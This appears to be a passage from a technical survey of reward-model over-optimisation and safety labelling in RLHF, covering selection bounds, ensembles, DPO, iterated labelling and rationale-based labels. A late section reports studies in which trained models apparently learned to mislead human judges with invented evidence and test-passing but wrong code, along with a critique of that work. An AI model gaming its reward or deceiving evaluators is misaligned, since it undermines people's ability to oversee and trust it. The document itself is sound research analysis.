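An unsafe answer can be selected because no safe answer passed the filter, or because it scored higher than the safe ones that did. The first case became rarer with more draws, since at least one safe answer was usually available. At 256 draws, the first case accounted for only 1.6 percentage points and the second for 11.7, so the ranking caused most of the remaining failures.

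The researchers repeated the test with another reward model, Skywork, keeping the answers, the filter and the safety judgements the same. This time the unsafe share fell as the number of draws increased, reaching 6.8%. Prompts with no safe alternative again accounted for 1.6 points, but unsafe answers beat safe ones only 5.3% of the time.

Skywork gave its highest scores to safe answers more often than the *Safe RLHF* reward model did, possibly because the latter was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. It may therefore reward an answer for carrying out a harmful request well, which would be consistent with its training labels. The experiment compares only two reward models and does not test this explanation, but it does show that a developer cannot judge a filter's safety without knowing which reward model will rank the answers that pass.

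The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, so some of the answers it flagged as unsafe may be harmless. A second filter, ShieldGemma, showed a similar pattern with the *Safe RLHF* reward model, although the unsafe share rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%. GPT-5 mini independently scored the chosen answers for both safety and usefulness, and its scores fell as the number of draws grew.

### A stricter measure of drift

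KL divergence is a weak limit because it depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. It is easiest to work with one plus this divergence, which Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient:

$$C=\sum_{\text{answers}}\frac{(\text{new probability})^2}{\text{starting probability}}$$

The coefficient $C$ is 1 for a policy that has not changed. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of one kind of answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 0.01 nats of KL divergence but raises $C$ to about 1,000.

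Wachi and colleagues use $C$ to limit amplification. They compare the final policy with a random choice among the accepted answers. If a share κ of the accepted answers is unsafe, the share among the chosen ones can differ from κ by at most

$$\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

Each accepted answer has a weight equal to the factor by which selection multiplied its probability. The weights average 1 and have a variance of $C-1$. The change in the unsafe share is the covariance between an answer's weight and whether it is unsafe, so it cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations.

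In the toy case, κ is 2.5%. If $C$ is 1.1, the chosen answers are unsafe at most 7.4% of the time, and if $C$ is 2, at most 18.1%. These limits hold for any number of draws and any reward model. Ordinary best-of-n has a coefficient of about half the number of accepted answers, so the bound is no longer useful once there are about 80 accepted answers, because it exceeds 100%.

Even a coefficient of 1 leaves the unsafe share at 2.5%. The chi-squared limit controls how much selection can add to the filter's mistakes, but no later step identifies the unsafe answers that the filter has already accepted, so only a better filter can reduce κ.

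The same reasoning applies to ordinary reward models. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the starting policy's answers, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

Low average error and a limit on drift are therefore enough to bound the damage, provided the developer uses squared error and measures drift by chi-squared divergence. ε must also measure the reward model's error relative to true quality rather than to the labels. The limit on drift also restricts improvement, since a policy with a coefficient of 4 can gain at most 1.7 standard deviations of true quality.

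Huang and colleagues built a selection method on this principle. Best-of-n uses n both to search for good answers and to restrain optimisation, so a developer cannot search harder without loosening the restraint. The new method has a separate setting, β, for the restraint. It draws n answers, subtracts a threshold λ from their scores, sets negative results to zero and divides by β. It chooses λ so that the resulting weights average 1, and then picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight:

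$$\text{weight}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\text{score}-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

This is pessimistic selection, because it treats an unusually high score on a rare answer as a possible mistake. The weight grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. In Gans's example, average acceptability reaches 0.88 with these weights, compared with a best of about 0.86 under a KL penalty, and the share of the bad third answer rises from 2% to only 4.5%.

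Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, pessimistic selection limits the loss from reward model errors to order ε, the best that any method can guarantee. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n cannot in general do better than order ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.001, the loss is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring other factors. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while pessimistic selection kept its gains. The developer still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on the reward model's error, which is unknown.

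Wachi and colleagues applied the same weights after a safety filter. In the toy case, the unsafe share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every number of draws when β was 1, but rose to 15.2% at 8,192 draws when β was 0.02. With language models, the method reduced amplification under the *Safe RLHF* reward model. Under Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. The answers Skywork scored highest tended to be safe, so following its scores less closely led to more unsafe answers.

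### Ensembles and the errors they share

Pessimistic selection treats every high score with the same suspicion, while an ensemble can single out the scores on which its reward models disagree. The simplest ensemble averages its members' scores, but one member's large mistake can still raise the average. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares this with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score that any member gives. The other uses

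$$\text{mean}-\lambda\times\text{variance}$$

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

The experiment used five reward models trained on the same data in different random orders. With best-of-n, both cautious rules prevented any fall in gold reward up to 12,500 draws, but plain averaging failed to prevent one when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented the fall only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the final gold reward. A KL penalty can therefore be useful even though it guarantees little, especially when another method handles the largest errors.

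Gold labels with random mistakes are a favourable test for an ensemble, because the mistakes affect each member differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels on two tasks, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and trained each into a reward model five times.

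The 25 reward models for each task and size performed almost identically on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. They disagreed more as policies were trained against one of them. Training on the labels had made the models rank familiar answers similarly, but how they ranked other answers still depended largely on chance.

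Reward models that shared pretraining were more likely to make the same mistakes, and they gave too high a score to answers the others rated highly. Ensembles of models with different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in later training, and both beat single reward models. Pretraining several models is expensive, so most developers would have to use ensembles that differ only in later training.

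Even the better ensembles did not remove some faults. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. Every reward model in an ensemble rewarded these faults, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

A simple sum shows the limit. Suppose each member's error has a part that all members share, with variance $s^2$, and an independent part with variance $u^2$. The average of $k$ members has an error variance of

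$$s^2+\frac{u^2}{k}$$

If both parts have a variance of 1, five members reduce the total from 2 to 1.2, and no number of members can reduce it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as the ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that would be best for the members' shared, biased reward.

With safety labels, the members of an ensemble could share much of their error, since each can learn the same bonus for refusing. An ensemble helps most against errors that vary between training runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues show are common. It offers little protection against over-rewarding a behaviour that all the labels favour.

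Combining safety scores also requires care because a model trained on comparisons can raise or lower all its scores for a prompt and still fit the data equally well. One member might score every answer to the dog question ten points lower than the others do. It would then always supply the lowest score, and the other members would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

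### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a separate reward model, so it might seem to avoid over-optimisation too. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward that would make a given policy the best one:

$$r=\beta\log\frac{\text{new probability}}{\text{starting probability}}+\text{constant for the prompt}$$

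DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy to predict the labels. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, with whatever errors result from the labels and the limited data.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two labelled answers change relative to each other. Suppose each starts at 1%. If training lowers the preferred answer to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%, the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss falls. But 1.45 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared, and some of these could be worse than either labelled answer.

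*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at several KL budgets in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models. A developer who chooses DPO to avoid a faulty reward model still needs some check other than the training labels to decide how far to train.

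## Whether better labels would close the gap

One way to check for over-optimisation is to pause training from time to time and ask people to judge the policy's current answers. Their judgements can also serve as new training labels. If over-optimisation comes from labels that are out of date, too narrow or mistaken, collecting better ones should reduce it.

### Fresh labels every week

Bai and colleagues used their newest policies to supply the high-scoring answers that their labelled data lacked. About once a week for five weeks, they had workers compare answers from these policies, added the comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons varied.

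The final reward model predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the original model, 70% for answers from best-of-n sampling and 67% for answers from the trained policies. It had trained on all three kinds of comparison, so unfamiliar answers do not explain the decline. Two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, so the labels become harder to predict where they matter most for training.

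In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained two policies using about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model's answers, and the other drew equally on all three sources. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. Because both sets had the same number of labels, its advantage came from which answers people had labelled. The choice of answers matters because the achievable gain rises slowly with the number of labels, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number in Aouad and colleagues' theory. But none of the weekly labels concerned harm, so the test is only indirect evidence about safety.

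### What several rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of repeated labelling. Suppose a policy moves a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, each round gains $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

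Covering the distance $d$ in $k$ labelling rounds instead of one adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gain, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.2, as in the earlier example, the gain over the distance to the single-round peak is 1.48 with one round, 2.50 with two, 3.53 with four and 4.55 with eight.

Fresh labels do not change α in this formula, so they do not reduce regressional error, the part caused by noise. The formula also predicts an unlimited gain from an unlimited number of rounds, which cannot be right. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short, but left testing this to others.

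Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained for 6,000 steps against a small reward model. In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence.

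However, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Average scores also understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, the two still moved apart at high KL divergence in every round.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round's labels still prevented the collapse, even though there were no more of them than in the first round. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' controlled test.

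How each round began mattered as much as the labels. Restarting from the original policy every time was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their answers had lost variety, so a better reward model had few differences to score. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last, because the distances add up only in that case. A developer who stopped every round at its peak might do better than these fixed-length runs.

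The gold model was right by definition in this experiment, whereas new labels from people could repeat the same mistake in every round.

### Labels for answers that nobody has compared

Fresh labels cover only the answers that the current policy gives. If the policy refuses nearly every provocative request, workers will mostly compare refusals, and the reward model will learn little about other kinds of answers.

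Bai and colleagues' proposal to have workers choose the best answer instead of the worst should add examples of good behaviour, if there are good answers to choose from. Anthropic's existing data had few of these, since only 2,000 of its 44,000 harmlessness comparisons used best-of-n answers and none used answers from trained policies. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found few acceptable answers even among the preferred ones, and choosing the better of two bad answers would still produce a poor example.

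A developer can also search for answers that the reward model scores wrongly. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find that model's mistakes. It starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM has a policy trained on the labels write a new answer. At each step, it picks from the five most likely continuations one that lowers the score while keeping the text fairly fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed labels and picks continuations that raise the score.

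The method keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair. It then adds the pair to the training data with the ranking corrected and trains a new reward model from scratch. The added pairs made the training sets about 10% larger. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on answers that another model had padded, misspelled or otherwise altered. On average, these changes reduced the new models' accuracy less than that of ordinary reward models, although capitalising harmful words was an exception.

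On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, another public safety dataset. With 512 test pairs in each, these drops amount to three and nine fewer correct verdicts. Retraining from scratch avoided a much larger drop on BeaverTails. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the old BeaverTails reward model on only the new pairs, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than chance.

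REFORM assumes that the policy trained on the labels writes good answers, and no one checks the new ones, so the method can pass on a fault in those labels. In one example, a user wants to put something in a friend's shampoo as a prank. REFORM produced a garbled refusal that the reward model scored at −3.56, below a suggestion of cat litter and crushed vitamins at 0.73. REFORM's rule adds the refusal to the training data as the better answer. That may be correct here, since the vitamins could cause an allergic reaction, but many such pairs could teach the reward model to score answers higher simply because they refuse.

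Pathmanathan and Huang's evaluation would not have revealed this, because they measured the resulting policies with a harmfulness score that gives a complete refusal the best possible mark. The method can make a reward model harder to exploit through spelling and padding, but its effect on over-refusal is unknown. They suggest having people label the new answers, which would address part of the problem.

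### Adding the reason to the label

A preference label records which answer the labeller chose but not why. In the two-feature example, a note such as "the other answer names a dose" would have shown that the labeller rejected that answer because it was harmful, not because it lacked an apology.

Reasons can also show which preferences matter most. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used the reason for a preference to set the strength of its label. They tested this in a simulated car race, not a conversation. A person compared two short drives and could explain a preference by calling the rejected drive unsafe, for instance because the car ran onto the grass.

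In one example, an ordinary preference becomes a label of 0.75 and a preference for safety becomes a label of 1. The model matches a label of 0.75 best when it scores the preferred option 1.1 points higher than the other. No finite lead is large enough to match a label of 1, so training keeps widening the gap. In tests with real users, adding safety reasons could make the driving significantly safer or reduce the kind of danger the user cared about most, but it sometimes made the driving slower or less safe in other ways.

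The harm in an answer may be much harder to see than a car leaving the track. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasons language models give when they judge which of two answers is better. The study used expert preferences with written explanations, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Another model then counted how many of these points appeared among the judge's reasons, matching each reason to at most one point.

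OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave far fewer of the experts' reasons. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the better answer, but o3 cited the other answer's excessive length and omission of the product's name, while o3-mini cited the better answer's emojis and layout. A policy could easily exploit a reward model that relies on layout, even though that model chose correctly in this case.

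Wang and colleagues then trained judges in two ways. One group earned a reward for the right verdict, and the other earned

$$\text{reward}=\text{match with the experts' reasons}\times\text{correct verdict}$$

where the second factor is 1 or 0. Both groups learned to give the right verdict at nearly the same rate during training, but their reasons diverged:

| Judge | Experts' reasons recovered, general tasks | Experts' reasons recovered, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
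|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 24% | 18% |
| Verdict only | 21% | 17% | 62% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37% | 25% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse, because careful checking rarely earned extra reward. Policies trained with the second kind of judge also scored higher on a creative-writing test, at 69% compared with 62% for policies trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, with overlapping margins of error.

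The improvement in safety judgements was much smaller. On the safety part of RM-Bench, a test of fine distinctions between answers, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2% for a judge with 14 billion parameters and stayed at 93.6% for one with 30 billion. The training data covered general conversation, code, science and other languages, so the method has not yet been properly tested on safety. The safety scores were also already high, which left little room to improve.

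A judge may list the experts' reasons without using them to reach its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, its verdicts began to contradict them. A judge trained to match people's reasons will also learn any mistakes in them.

### Whether training teaches models to fool their judges

Better labels in any of these forms depend on people recognising a bad answer. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which predicts what people will believe, would exploit every case where they fail to recognise one. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an honest admission of ignorance. The other confidently explained that there are 270 electors, but there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. The reward models scored the misleading answer much higher. The researchers had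 written both answers themselves, so the example does not show that training produces misleading answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to show that preference training teaches models to mislead people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs, then asked people to judge each model's output from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and its supporting argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of a model they were judging.

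Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against a reward model trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when a program passed its two easiest tests, because they had seen people check programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
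|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose but correctness barely improved. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they had not become careless. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' tests.

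These figures are now weak evidence about ordinary preference training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original claims. The original measurements may still show how people respond to answers from a policy trained on a badly flawed reward, but training without those bugs might never produce such a policy. The review includes no corrected version of the other two experiments, so it remains unclear whether the claims hold for those.

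Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general argument that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and some later evidence supports it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. On questions about politics, vague qualifiers rose by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. The tests measured the language in the answers, not whether people came to believe anything false.

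Proposed remedies include giving judges more time, or help from another model that criticises the answer, argues the opposite case or writes tests. Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had been almost perfect at finding faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' programming model. That model came from the disputed training setup, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would do elsewhere.

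The most direct way to improve safety labels is to have experts do the labelling. A vet would immediately recognise the danger of raisins, even if the answer recommending them was persuasive.

### Whose judgement the label records

Experts can settle some questions of safety, such as whether raisins poison dogs, but not all of them. People may agree on what an answer that jokes about a religion would do and still disagree on whether it is harmful. In such cases, part of the gap between labels and true safety depends on whose idea of harm a developer adopts.

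*DICES Dataset* (2023) collected over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations from large groups of people who varied in age, gender, ethnicity and country. It kept every rating along with the rater's background, instead of reducing each conversation to one verdict, and modelled how disagreements related to these backgrounds. *GRASP* (2023), which analyses disagreement between groups, describes one part of the dataset, in which 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations on 16 aspects of safety. They came in roughly equal numbers from 12 groups, defined by three age ranges and four racial or ethnic categories.

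The choice of raters can reverse a label. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another consider a joke harmful. If four-fifths of the raters come from the first group, 64% of all raters call the joke harmful. If four-fifths come from the second, only 46% do, and the majority label changes. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would make either figure more precise but would not reduce the difference between them. A reward model trained on the combined votes would learn a single score for the joke that depends on the mix of raters.

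Disagreement of this kind is probably rarer in ordinary use than in DICES. Its creators chose conversations that would show the effect of a varied group of raters, and the people in those conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot. The creators also acknowledge that 1,340 conversations is a small number, and that more work is needed on how such disagreements should affect safety decisions.

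Measuring these differences takes many judgements. With 123 raters in 12 groups, each group has only about ten members, so a group's verdict on a single conversation has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Differences between groups can be measured reliably only over many conversations. If Anthropic had used 123 raters for each of its first 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, it would have needed about 5.2 million judgements. DICES describes plans to study how many raters each conversation needs and how much of the variation a smaller set of raters could capture.
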